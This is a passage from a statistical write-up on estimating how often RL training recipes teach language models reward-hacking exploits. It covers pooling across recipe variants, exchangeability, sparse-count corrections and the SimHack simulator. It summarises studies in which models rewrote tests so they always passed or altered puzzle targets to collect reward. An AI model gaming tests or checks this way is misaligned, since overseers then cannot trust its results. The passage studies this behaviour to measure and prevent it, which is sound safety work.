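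Double-zero variants become informative if the analysis assumes that baseline rates are similar across variants. Suppose Z's baseline rate comes from the beta distribution fitted to the six variants in the running example, with a mean of 10% and M = 6.36. The probability that all twenty of Z's runs are clean is then 38% if the change has no effect and 49% if it cuts the odds to a sixth. Z is therefore slight evidence that the change works, whereas with the 0.5 correction it counts as evidence of no effect.

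Burke and colleagues had the same problem with a Bayesian logistic model. Its binomial likelihood could handle trials with a zero in one group, but a trial with zeros in both groups (a double-zero trial) disrupted the computation, so they added a correction to that trial alone. The model gave each trial its own baseline risk with a vague prior, and the counts in a double-zero trial don't prevent that risk from approaching zero.

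### Models that let both conditions vary

The assumption of one shared odds ratio may be wrong, since a penalty could work well in small models and badly in large ones. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya allow for this by giving each condition its own beta-binomial distribution, with the same intraclass correlation ρ in both. The approximate variance of a variant's log odds ratio becomes

[1 + (n₁ − 1)ρ] / [n₁p₁(1 − p₁)] + [1 + (n₂ − 1)ρ] / [n₂p₂(1 − p₂)]

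where p₁ and p₂ are the exploit rates in the changed and baseline conditions. They also adapt the Mantel-Haenszel weights to the extra variation. With ten runs in every cell, the adjustment cancels out of the estimate, which remains 0.17, but it multiplies the variance by 1 + 9ρ. At ρ = 0.136, the 95% interval for X, Y and Z widens from 0.02–1.54 to about 0.006–4.6.

In Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya's simulations, the adapted Mantel-Haenszel estimate was very biased, and they advise against it. Inverse-variance pooling was also somewhat biased when the true odds ratio differed from 1. So neither method clearly solves the problem when the effect varies between variants.

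Their model also draws a variant's two rates independently, which is implausible for training recipes because a variant that exploits often at baseline will probably exploit often under the changed condition too. Ignoring this correlation can bring back the false effect from the start of this section. For the two variants with unequal numbers of runs, a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.136 that estimates each condition's family mean separately gives means of 15% at baseline and 25% after the change. That gap is smaller than the one between 8% and 32%, but neither variant shows any difference between conditions.

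A *bivariate mixed model* avoids this problem by giving each variant two log odds, one per condition, and estimating how strongly they are correlated. However, three variants are too few to estimate the model's five parameters: two averages, two spreads and the correlation.

### Which method for how many variants?

Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off on simulated meta-analyses of 3, 6 and 12 studies, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. They used the mean squared error of the risk ratio to compare the bivariate mixed model with three corrections: the fixed 0.5, the correction by arm size and a new hybrid.

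| Studies | Better method |
|---|---|
| 3 | corrections, in nearly all settings |
| 6 | corrections, in most settings |
| 12 | mixed model, in most settings |

They add, citing another simulation study, that the mixed model also needs enough events, for example more than ten across the two groups. X, Y and Z have three variants and six exploits, which is too few of each.

The comparison is a poor guide to rare exploits, however. In the simulations with no treatment effect, control risks ranged evenly from 1% to 99%, so events were typically common, and zeros arose mainly because many groups were small. Corrections also score well on mean squared error when data are scarce, because they pull every estimate towards no effect, which makes the estimates less variable. A laboratory that wants to know whether a countermeasure works may care more about the resulting bias. The comparison also left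 out the Mantel-Haenszel and Peto methods and the beta-binomial model.

The hybrid correction, which Wei and colleagues recommend for few studies, has a further weakness. Its risk ratio is

(a + 0.5)/(n₁ + 1) · (n₂ + 0.5)/(c + 0.5)

This gives 3.4 for 0 of 5 changed runs and 0 of 20 baseline runs, which is almost as misleading as the fixed correction. Even when both conditions have 0 of 10, it gives 0.95, which makes the treatment look slightly safer, whichever condition the analyst gives that label.

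*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), the current Cochrane Handbook chapter, says that Mantel-Haenszel is generally preferable to inverse variance for fixed-effect analyses, because inverse variance relies on standard errors that are poor when data are sparse. It does not recommend Peto's method as a default but says that it performs well when events are very rare. It advises against pooling risk differences without a clear reason to expect them to be consistent, since relative effects tend to vary less between studies. It also says that studies with no events in either group contribute no information about the odds ratio or the risk ratio.

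The chapter also warns that these problems can affect events with risks as high as 1 in 10, a range that includes the exploit rates considered here. For a few variants with ten runs per condition, the uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio with an exact interval is the most defensible choice. The laboratory can also report the risk difference and the counts for every variant, to show how many variants had no exploits.

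### Partial pooling in a biology trial

A randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory shows how partial pooling can help compare two conditions when few participants succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet only. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

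The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. Only 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) succeeded with the models, and 5 of 76 (6.6%) succeeded without them. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result gave very little evidence about whether the models helped.

After seeing this, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to the successes and failures on all five tasks. Two models used each task's totals, and two used individual participants' results. In each pair, one model kept the tasks separate and the other partially pooled them. Cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts data left out of the fit, favoured the partially pooled model of individual participants. That model also gave each participant a skill level, because the same person's results on different tasks are not independent.

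For the three core tasks, the chosen model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, it estimated 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that language models help.

The estimate for the core tasks thus rose from below 1 to above 1. The language model group had done better on four of the five tasks, and the statistical model used those results to inform its estimates for tasks with sparse data. Much of the information came from cell culture, where 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without. These rates give a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. Because the statistical model pools effects on the log-odds scale, an effect of that size would raise the success rate on a rarely completed task by nearly 80%. This may be one reason the estimate for a new task exceeds the risk ratio for cell culture.

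Whether the borrowing is justified depends on how similar the tasks are. In participants' chat logs, the language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect on cloning, but the statistical model did not take it into account. With only five tasks, the interval for a new task depends partly on the prior for how much the effect varies. Hong and colleagues found broadly similar pooled effects with the other three models, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

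## When can learning rates, model sizes and environment versions share information?

Variants can share information through one distribution of exploit rates if, before seeing the counts, the laboratory has no reason to expect the exploit more often in some variants than in others. If it knows or suspects that a setting matters, it should model that setting's effect and pool only the remaining differences. This works reasonably well for learning rates, because their values have an order. The effect of model size is harder to model, because it may appear suddenly above some threshold. Environment versions without the loophole should be left out of the analysis.

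### What exchangeability assumes

Partial pooling depends on judging the variants exchangeable. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979; journal version 1981), Lindley and Novick call units exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change the joint probability of their results. For the six variants, this means that before any training, the laboratory would have considered no exploits from A and four from D exactly as likely as four from A and none from D, and would have had no preference in a bet on which variant would exploit most often.

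Rates can differ enormously and still be exchangeable, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones are high. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, recalls that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972 to an exchangeable prior for schools because records showed that schools differ widely. Gelman answers that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". If earlier records show which schools do well, the analyst can add those records to the model as a predictor.

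The textbook by Gelman and colleagues has a well-known example, retold in the study notes *Modelos Jerarquicos*, about the 1981 divorce rates of eight US states. Without the states' names, the eight rates are exchangeable. Once we learn that one of the states is Nevada, where divorce was known to be unusually common, the rates are no longer exchangeable, even though we haven't seen any of them.

Prompt orders provide a similar contrast among training recipes. Deng and colleagues label their two random prompt orders 1 and 2. These labels contain no information about hacking, so the two recipes are exchangeable. Two other recipes sort the prompts by how often the model hacked them before training, one from low to high and the other from high to low, so their labels might well be informative about hacking.

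The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed what follows from exchangeability. If runs scored 0 or 1 belong to a sequence that could continue indefinitely and is exchangeable throughout, the probability of any particular n results with y exploits has the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^y · (1 − θ)^(n − y) · p(θ) dθ

The runs therefore behave like independent trials with a shared rate θ, which is itself drawn from a distribution p(θ). *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) applies the same reasoning to the rates of several groups. If those rates are exchangeable, they behave like draws from a common distribution, which is the first step of the beta-binomial model. The theorem proves only that such a distribution exists, so choosing a beta distribution is an additional assumption.

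Exchangeability also has a drawback. As a reader points out in a comment on Gelman's post, the analyst commits in advance to ignoring the order of the observations. For the six variants, A's estimated exploit rate under the beta-binomial model is 3.9% no matter which of the other five produced the four exploiting runs. Most researchers would have been more worried about A if those runs had come from B, which differs from A only in having a lower learning rate.

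Gelman argues that pooling unrelated quantities does little harm, because they will probably differ so much that the model will estimate a large spread and barely pool them. That protection fails when the counts contain too little information about the spread, as in the running example without D. With so few exploits, the laboratory has to justify exchangeability mainly from what it knows about its recipes. *Exchangeability and Data Analysis* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1993) discusses how far judgements of similarity can be based on data and how far they rest on "pure faith".

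### Exchangeable given a setting

Variants that are not exchangeable overall may still be exchangeable within groups that share a setting. Lindley and Novick call units exchangeable given Y if the results of units with the same value of Y are exchangeable. Bernardo describes a drug trial with several doses and patients of both sexes from different ethnic groups. He would hesitate to treat all the responses as exchangeable, but often finds this reasonable for patients with the same dose, sex and ethnic group.

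A laboratory rarely has several variants with the same learning rate, so it cannot simply pool within groups. It can use a regression instead:

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = a + b·xᵢ + uᵢ

Here xᵢ is the setting of variant i, b is the setting's effect on the log odds of the exploit, and uᵢ is the variant's remaining deviation. Only the deviations uᵢ have to be exchangeable. Partial pooling then pulls each variant's estimate towards the regression line, so variants with different settings no longer move towards the same average. Leaving a known setting out of the model fixes b at exactly zero, an assumption that someone replying under Gelman's post called false in almost any real situation.

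The order of the learning rates matters even if the laboratory doesn't know the sign of b, which determines whether higher learning rates make the exploit more or less likely. Because A's learning rate lies between those of B and C, the laboratory would still expect A's exploit rate to be closer to B's and to C's than B's and C's are to each other. That expectation alone makes the three variants non-exchangeable.

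Some measurements should stay out of the regression. Lindley and Novick describe a treatment after which 50% of patients recover, compared with 40% in the control group. Among men and women separately, however, the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher in the control group, and they prefer the control for a new patient. They then use the same numbers for two varieties of a plant, replacing recovery with high yield and sex with tall or short growth. In this case, they prefer the variety that does better overall, although it does worse among both tall and short plants.

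A natural explanation is that a plant's variety affects its height, while a treatment does not affect a patient's sex. Model size and learning rate are like the patient's sex, because the laboratory chooses them before training. The share of problems that a model solves after 50 steps is like the plant's height, because the learning rate affects it. Adjusting for that share could hide part of the learning rate's effect, and nobody knows its value before a run starts.

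A regression covering all six variants would need an intercept and four slopes, one each for learning rate, model size, environment version and rollouts per prompt, which is too many coefficients. Without further assumptions, the results of D, E and F would only determine their own slopes and would provide no information about A. To use these results in estimating A, the laboratory has to state how large each effect could plausibly be, for example with a normal prior centred on zero. The narrower the prior, the more the variant contributes to the estimate for A. The prior weight M expresses the same kind of judgement, but with a single number for all variants.

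### Learning rates and infinite slopes

Researchers usually change learning rates by factors, so the natural predictor is the logarithm of the learning rate. Let x be the number of doublings relative to the target's learning rate, so that x is −1 at half that rate, 0 at that rate and 1 at twice that rate. Suppose ten runs at each rate included 0, 0 and 4 exploiting runs, respectively.

These counts are good evidence that the learning rate matters. If it made no difference, all four exploiting runs would come from the highest rate only 0.8% of the time. But maximum likelihood cannot estimate the slope. If the line passes through 40% at the highest learning rate, the chance that the other twenty runs are all clean is 56% with a slope of 2.5 and 96% with a slope of 5, and it approaches 100% as the slope increases. The best-fitting slope is therefore infinite, and the fitted exploit rate for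 the target is exactly zero.

Statisticians call this *separation*. Software may print a warning or a very large slope with an even larger standard error, which makes the usual confidence interval useless. The profile likelihood still gives a lower limit for the slope, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to infinity, so each doubling of the learning rate at least triples the odds of the exploit.

David Firth's 1993 penalty makes the estimate finite by adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. For this regression, this is equivalent to adding one exploiting run and one clean run, split among the three variants according to their influence on the fit. This total does not grow with the number of variants, as it would with a continuity correction of 0.5 per variant. The alternative is to put a prior on the slope. The table compares the resulting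 exploit rates. The fits leave out the deviations uᵢ because three variants are too few to estimate them.

| Method | Half the target's learning rate | Target | Twice the target's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Firth's penalty | 0.4% | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Normal prior on the slope, standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 34.6% |
| Normal prior on the slope, standard deviation 1 | 2.4% | 9.0% | 28.5% |
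| Beta-binomial, learning rate ignored | 3.3% | 3.3% | 33.3% |

The beta-binomial model treats the two clean variants alike. The regressions estimate a much higher exploit rate for the target than for the variant with half its learning rate, because the target's learning rate is closer to that of the variant that exploited. The target's estimated rate also depends on the prior for the effect of learning rate. With a standard deviation of 1, doubling the learning rate would rarely change the odds of an exploit by more than a factor of about seven. A laboratory that finds this believable would get an estimate for the target nearly twice as high as it would with a standard deviation of 2.

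The slope is also infinite in the running example, where variants B, A and C, in order of increasing learning rate, had 0, 0 and 1 exploiting runs. This is not evidence of a strong effect, because a single exploiting run would come from the highest of three learning rates a third of the time even if the learning rate had no effect.

Firth's penalty gives rates of 1.7%, 4.6% and 12.2% for these three variants. Together, these rates imply an average of 1.85 exploiting runs in thirty, although only one occurred. Adding one exploit changes a count of forty only slightly but doubles a count of one, so a prior based on earlier experiments is preferable for rare exploits.

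Fitting a straight line also assumes that the effect of the learning rate never reverses. But a very high learning rate can make training collapse, and a collapsed model does not learn the exploit. The regression is therefore safer when the target learning rate is between the tested ones than when it is outside their range.

### More rollouts per prompt

Deng and colleagues found in their experiments that more rollouts per prompt could make hacking take over earlier, which is evidence about the direction of variant F's effect. They suggest that a model making more attempts is more likely to produce a rare hack and then have it reinforced.

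A laboratory that accepts this explanation can replace exchangeability with a formula. Suppose that F uses four times as many rollouts as A and that a run learns the exploit if the exploit turns up at least once. A run of F then has four times as many chances, and the two exploit probabilities satisfy

θ_F = 1 − (1 − θ_A)^4

F's observed rate of 10% corresponds to 2.6% for A. Fitting A's ten clean runs together with F's one exploit in ten runs gives 2.1% for A, because each clean run of F now counts as four clean runs of A.

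The assumption that one discovery is enough is probably too strong. Lyu and colleagues found that the first exploit to take hold had already appeared in hundreds of rewarded responses. If an exploit has to be common before it spreads, four times as many rollouts might change the probability by much more or much less than this formula implies. In that case, F's effect should be treated as uncertain, with a prior that favours higher rates.

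### Model size and model family

D, the larger model, produced four of the six exploiting runs, so the exploit rate may rise with size. Data from two sizes cannot establish whether the rise is gradual. If models below a certain size rarely find the exploit and those above it often do, a line through the two sizes gives misleading rates for the sizes in between, and D's runs provide little information about A.

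Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported thresholds of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In simulated tasks such as traffic control, they found cases where a more capable agent suddenly behaved differently and its true performance fell sharply.

Newer experiments with language models show a less orderly pattern. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. A model can solve the puzzle or alter either file so that the test passes anyway. They trained eight models with three to eight billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but not the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

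The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by another model before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, its hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another family, hardly hacked even with the hacks included.

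Khalifa and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable after fine-tuning. However, the effect of size is uncertain because they updated all the weights of the models with three or four billion parameters but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger ones. They also don't report repeated runs with different seeds, so part of the difference between models may be due to chance.

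The models also learned different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed, as the hacks in its fine-tuning data had often done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no such fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. When all hacks count, the rate is 96% for the 7B model and 61% for the 3B model. When only rewritten tests count, the 7B model's rate is still 96%, but the 3B model's is 0%. Before pooling counts across model sizes, a laboratory must decide whether it wants the probability of one specific exploit or of any exploit.

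*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction of earlier Anthropic experiments, also found larger differences between model families than between sizes within a family. The researchers fine-tuned four models on invented documents describing three hacks, then trained them on coding problems where the hacks worked, with two seeds per model. All four Olmo runs (two each at 7B and 32B) learned to hack, and none of the four GPT-OSS runs (two each at 20B and 120B) did.

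Across both families, 4 of the 8 runs hacked, a rate of 50% that matches neither family. The moment method gives ρ = 1 and therefore M = 0, so one model's runs don't help predict another's. Eight runs are weak evidence for such an extreme value. If every run had a 50% chance of hacking, the two runs of each model would agree in all four models 6% of the time. But the result is still a reason not to treat families as exchangeable when earlier results already suggest which one hacks more.

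The split may come from the models' earlier training rather than their families. The Olmo models started from checkpoints taken before their usual instruction training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training.

A model family's ranking can also change with the experiment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without being asked, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 in fewer than 5%.

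GPT-OSS was the more hack-prone family in EleutherAI's experiments but the less hack-prone one in the UK reproduction. The two setups differed in their exploits, preparation and comparison models, any of which could explain the reversal. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a family's tendency in one environment carries over to another.

These results don't establish a direction for the effect of size within a family. Size made no difference to which models hacked in the eight runs of Golechha and colleagues, and for Qwen2.5 the direction of its effect depended on the fine-tuning. A wide prior centred on no effect is therefore reasonable for D, and with that prior D contributes little to the estimate for A.

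### Environment versions and structural zeros

Variant E, the earlier environment version, had no exploits in ten runs. If that version contains the loophole, the count is a *sampling zero*, meaning the exploit could have emerged but did not. If the loophole did not exist yet, the count is a *structural zero*, meaning no number of runs would have produced the exploit, so the ten runs provide no information about A.

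Including a structural zero makes the target look safer. With all six variants, the estimate for A is 3.9% and its upper bound is 13.4%. Without E, the structural zero, the family mean rises from 10% to 12%, M rises from 6.4 to 7.6, and the estimate for A rises to 5.2%, with an upper bound of 15.6%.

A count of zero exploits in ten runs doesn't show whether the loophole is absent from E or present but not exploited in those runs. Suppose the laboratory considers the two equally likely beforehand. The fitted beta distribution gives a 52% chance of ten clean runs if the loophole is present, and ten clean runs are certain if it is absent. Observing ten clean runs therefore raises the probability that the loophole is absent from 50% to only 66%. A hundred clean runs would raise it to only about 87%, because some variants with the loophole have very low exploit rates.

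Testing the environment directly takes fewer resources and is much more informative. The laboratory can write the exploit by hand, submit it to the old version's grader and see whether it earns the reward. If it does, the old version has the loophole and E stays in the pool. If it doesn't, the laboratory should check whether some variation of the exploit works before leaving E out. It should also run the same test on the target recipe, because a patched loophole there would make a pooled estimate of 3.9% for A meaningless.

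Structural zeros sometimes occur by design. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models with the same reinforcement learning setup but with the hacks disabled. Those runs help measure what else the training changes, but they do not belong in the denominator of a hacking rate.

The four GPT-OSS runs from the same study are the opposite case. None learned to hack, but the loopholes worked, since the Olmo models exploited them in the same environment. In another set of runs, because of a configuration error, the prompt also described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models then learned to hack, including both GPT-OSS models, so it would have been a mistake to exclude the earlier GPT-OSS runs as structural zeros.

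If an environment version only makes the loophole harder to find, its runs still provide some information, so the laboratory can keep the version and give it an effect on the log odds, with a prior that favours lower rates. The width of that prior should depend on the change. Renaming a test file may hardly matter, while removing a description of the exploit from the prompt can apparently reduce a high rate to almost zero.

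A new environment version can also change what the laboratory's exploit count includes. EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the rewards from an exploitable checker and a secure one. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty solutions that passed because the exploitable checker had too few tests. Later versions of the dataset contain fewer of these false hacks. Counts from before and after such a change are comparable only if someone applies the same definition to both, for example by reclassifying the stored answers.

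### Sharing training dynamics with SimHack

The regression models so far relate each recipe's settings to its final exploit rate. SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, instead learns how hacking spreads during training and applies this to new recipes. Its dataset contains 325 runs of 33 recipes with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model could write its own tests for programming problems. In the other 20, it could pass by memorising examples shown in the prompt.

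A run's *onset* is again the first step at which at least half of its rollouts are hacks, or the last step if it never reaches half. Onset varied with every part of the recipe that the researchers changed. More rollouts could make onset earlier, and putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Changing the learning rate also changed how hacking developed. A model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, so the initial hacking rate alone is a poor predictor of onset.

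For every prompt, SimHack keeps the probabilities that the model solves the problem, hacks or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities for the prompts in the batch. Each attempt then changes the probabilities for its own prompt and for others, by amounts the simulator learns from real runs. To forecast a new recipe, SimHack starts from the new model's behaviour before training and follows the recipe's prompt order, number of rollouts and learning rate.

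In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model with one recipe, then used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model. For comparison, they forecast one half of each recipe's ten real runs from the other half, averaging over 100 random splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
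| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The error of 11.3% is close to the best possible in this test. The medians of the two halves always lie on opposite sides of the median of all ten runs, so even a forecaster who knew the overall median would miss by roughly 12%. With only eight recipes, some luck may be involved. SimHack's advantage almost disappears at the 20th percentile, which describes runs that start hacking unusually early. Its ten small runs also took less compute, about 133 GPU-hours in total compared with about 245 for five runs of one target recipe.

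Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four hand-designed prompt orders that seemed likely to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing runs, because the researchers chose the orders before training on them.

In the detailed results, the reported errors for the recipe with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ are exactly zero for both SimHack and the real runs, on both the median and the 20th percentile. Ten runs with random variation would not all reach onset at the same step. Probably none of them reached it, every onset was set to the last step, and SimHack predicted this correctly. This is an inference from the errors, since the paper does not list the individual onsets. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five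 real runs, so the comparison hardly changes.

If the inference is right, a moderate change in the learning rate had a large effect. The other seven recipes used 7 × 10⁻⁵, a little over twice the lower rate, and at least some of their runs reached onset. Treating all eight recipes as exchangeable would therefore have been unwise. But the lower rate may only have delayed onset, since the larger model's runs in this suite averaged just 193 steps. An exploit probability applies to a specific length of training, so a variant with a lower learning rate may need more steps before its count is comparable.

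SimHack can transfer information between such different recipes, even if their onsets differ, because it assumes that rewarded attempts change later behaviour in much the same way once the starting behaviour and settings are known. This assumption is a form of exchangeability given the settings, and detailed data from every step support it. A laboratory with only one exploit count per variant has no comparable data.

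The tests also concern exploits common enough for a median onset to be informative. If an exploit emerges in 4% of runs, the median run never reaches onset, and the forecast has to be accurate for the few runs that do. The simulator's initial probabilities are also least reliable for such rare exploits. Deng and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about a million attempts in total. An exploit that appears once in ten million attempts would probably be missing from all of them. SimHack replaces zero estimates with a small positive value, a continuity correction, to compute log odds, so its forecast for a very rare exploit would depend on that value.

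## How much can an unsuitable variant bias the result, and what limits the damage?

If a laboratory pools a recipe that exploits in 20% of its runs with five variants that exploit in 2%, complete pooling estimates the recipe's rate at 5% on average, and partial pooling at about 14%. Priors that let a variant leave the group can remove most of this bias once the exploit has appeared several times in the recipe's own runs. They don't help when there are no exploits in those runs, because a risky recipe can produce the same zero count as a safe one.

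### How far the estimate moves

Let p be the target's true exploit probability and n its number of runs. Complete pooling gives every run the same weight, so its average error is the run-weighted mean of all the true rates, minus p:

bias = Σnᵢθᵢ / Σnᵢ − p

If a target with a 20% exploit rate has ten runs, and five other variants with a 2% rate have ten runs each, the pooled rate averages (2 + 1)/60, or 5%, a bias of −15 percentage points. The bias grows with more data from the other variants. The pooled rate would average 11% with one such variant and 2.4% with fifty.

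Under partial pooling, the estimate is (y + Mμ)/(n + M). The exploit count y averages np, so if μ and M are fixed,

bias = (np + Mμ)/(n + M) − p = M/(M + n) · (μ − p)

The bias is the weight on the family mean multiplied by the difference between the family mean and the target's rate. For M = 6.36 and a family mean of 5%, the weight is 0.39 and the difference is −15 points, so the bias is −5.8 points and the estimate averages 14.2%. Additional runs of the target reduce the weight. With fifty runs of the target and the same family mean and M, the bias would be only −1.7 points.

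Fixing M at 6.36 can understate the bias, because the laboratory would normally estimate M from the same six counts. A typical result is two exploiting runs for the target, one for another variant and none for the other four. The moment method then gives M = 38, because these counts vary only a little more than they would by chance. The estimate for the target falls to 8.1%, although exactly 20% of its own runs exploited, which is its true rate.

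### Lower average error and a bound that fails

A biased pooled estimate can still be closer to the truth on average than an unpooled one, because pooling reduces random variation. The usual measure of both bias and variation is the root mean squared error, the square root of bias² plus variance. The table shows this error for the target at 20%, along with how often the one-sided 95% upper bound falls below the true rate.

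| Method | Average estimate | Root mean squared error | Upper bound below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 20% | 12.6 points | never |
| Partial pooling, M = 6.36, μ = 5% | 14.2% | 9.7 points | 11% of the time |
| Partial pooling, M and μ estimated | 12% | 13.5 points | 56% of the time |
| Complete pooling | 5% | 15.2 points | 98% of the time |

With fixed M, partial pooling has the smallest error, even for this badly matched target. It also reduces the error for the five safe variants from 4.4 to 2.9 points. However, the upper bound for the risky recipe fails about 10% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

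The two results are compatible because the squared error counts overestimates as well as underestimates. When the target exploits in four of ten runs, its separate rate of 40% is far above the true rate of 20%, and partial pooling lowers it to 26%. Most of the gain comes from corrections like this, in data where nobody would have overlooked the exploit. With one or two exploiting runs, which happens 57% of the time, the pooled estimate is further from the true rate than the separate one. With none, the pooled upper bound is 8.7%, less than half the true rate, while the separate bound of 25.9% is imprecise but lies above it.

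Estimating M removes even the advantage in average error. The third row of the table shows the results of applying the moment method to each simulated set of six counts. Often the counts look compatible with equal rates, so the method pools the target almost completely with the safe variants. Its bound then fails more than half the time. A laboratory that judges a pooling method only by its average error across recipes would miss these failures, because they are concentrated in the one recipe it should worry about.

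### A safe target among risky variants

Now suppose the target exploits in 2% of runs and the other five variants in 20%. The complete pooling estimate averages 17%. The partial pooling estimate, with M = 6.36 and a family mean of 17%, averages 7.8%, almost four times the true rate. The bias is the same size as before, 5.8 points, but this time partial pooling has a larger root mean squared error than no pooling (6.4 points versus 4.4).

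The reason is that a recipe with a rate of 2% nearly always produces a count of zero or one, so its separate rate varies little and there is little variation for pooling to remove. For fixed M and μ, partial pooling has the smaller error only if

|μ − p| < √[p(1 − p) · (1/n + 2/M)]

For ten runs and M = 6.36, the limit is 26 percentage points when p is 20% and 9 points when p is 2%. Both targets lie 15 points from their family mean, so only the 20% target is within its limit. The limit shrinks as the target's rate falls, so rare exploits need a closer match between variants, in percentage points, than common ones do.

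Squared error gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size, but overestimating a safe recipe is usually less harmful than underestimating a risky one. An overestimate may lead the laboratory to spend runs on a problem that doesn't exist, or to reject the best recipe in the family. An underestimate may lead it to deploy a model that has learned the exploit.

### Letting a variant leave the group

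A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the target variant does not belong with the other variants. It gives some probability to a prior based on those variants and the rest to a weak prior that ignores them. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues used this idea for cancer trials in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (2016). In their EXNEX (exchangeability-nonexchangeability) model, each group either shares a common distribution with the rest or has its own prior, and the data update the probability of each.

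In a simple version with a single target, suppose the other five variants produced one exploit in fifty runs. The borrowing prior is Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2% and the weight of fifty runs. The weak prior is Beta(1, 1), under which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Each prior has a probability of 50%.

After the target's runs, Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by the chance that its prior gave to the observed count. For three exploiting runs in ten, that chance is 0.32% under Beta(1, 49) and 9.1% under Beta(1, 1). The weight on borrowing falls to 0.32/(0.32 + 9.1), or 3%. The estimate for the target averages the two posterior means, 4/60 and 4/12, using the new weights:

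0.03 · 6.7% + 0.97 · 33.3% = 32%

The same calculation for other counts gives the following:

| Exploit count | Weight on borrowing | Estimate | Chance of this count at 20% | Chance of this count at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 90% | 2.3% | 10.7% | 81.7% |
| 1 of 10 | 61% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 21.0% | 30.2% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 3% | 32.4% | 20.1% | 0.1% |

The mixture works well when the exploit has emerged more than once. For a target with a true rate of 20%, the estimate averages about 21%, so the bias has almost disappeared. But its root mean squared error is about 13 points, slightly more than without pooling, so protecting against an unsuitable family cancels the whole reduction in error that partial pooling with fixed M achieved.

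The laboratory's count for recipe A is zero, and in this case the mixture gives no protection. The weight on borrowing rises to 90%, and the upper bound on the target's rate is 7.6%. Yet a recipe that exploits in 20% of its runs produces ten clean runs about one time in nine, and when that happens the laboratory becomes more confident that the recipe resembles its safe relatives.

The 90% weight on borrowing is also not good evidence that the variants are similar. It is so high largely because exploits are frequent under the weak prior, so ten clean runs have only a one in eleven chance of occurring. If the weak prior were instead the beta distribution fitted to the six variants in the running example, with a mean of 10% and M = 6.36, the weight on borrowing after ten clean runs would be 62%, but the estimate would hardly change, at 2.5%. A laboratory should therefore not report the posterior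 weight as the probability that its variants are exchangeable.

The prior weight deserves more attention because ten clean runs can barely correct it. In *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, Best, Price and colleagues (2021) combine a prior based on the rest of a trial's patients with a weak prior centred on no effect. They then use a *tipping point analysis* to find the smallest prior weight on the borrowed data at which the trial can establish that the treatment works in the subgroup. The laboratory can run the same analysis for ten clean runs.

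| Prior weight on borrowing | Estimate after 0 of 10 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| 38% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
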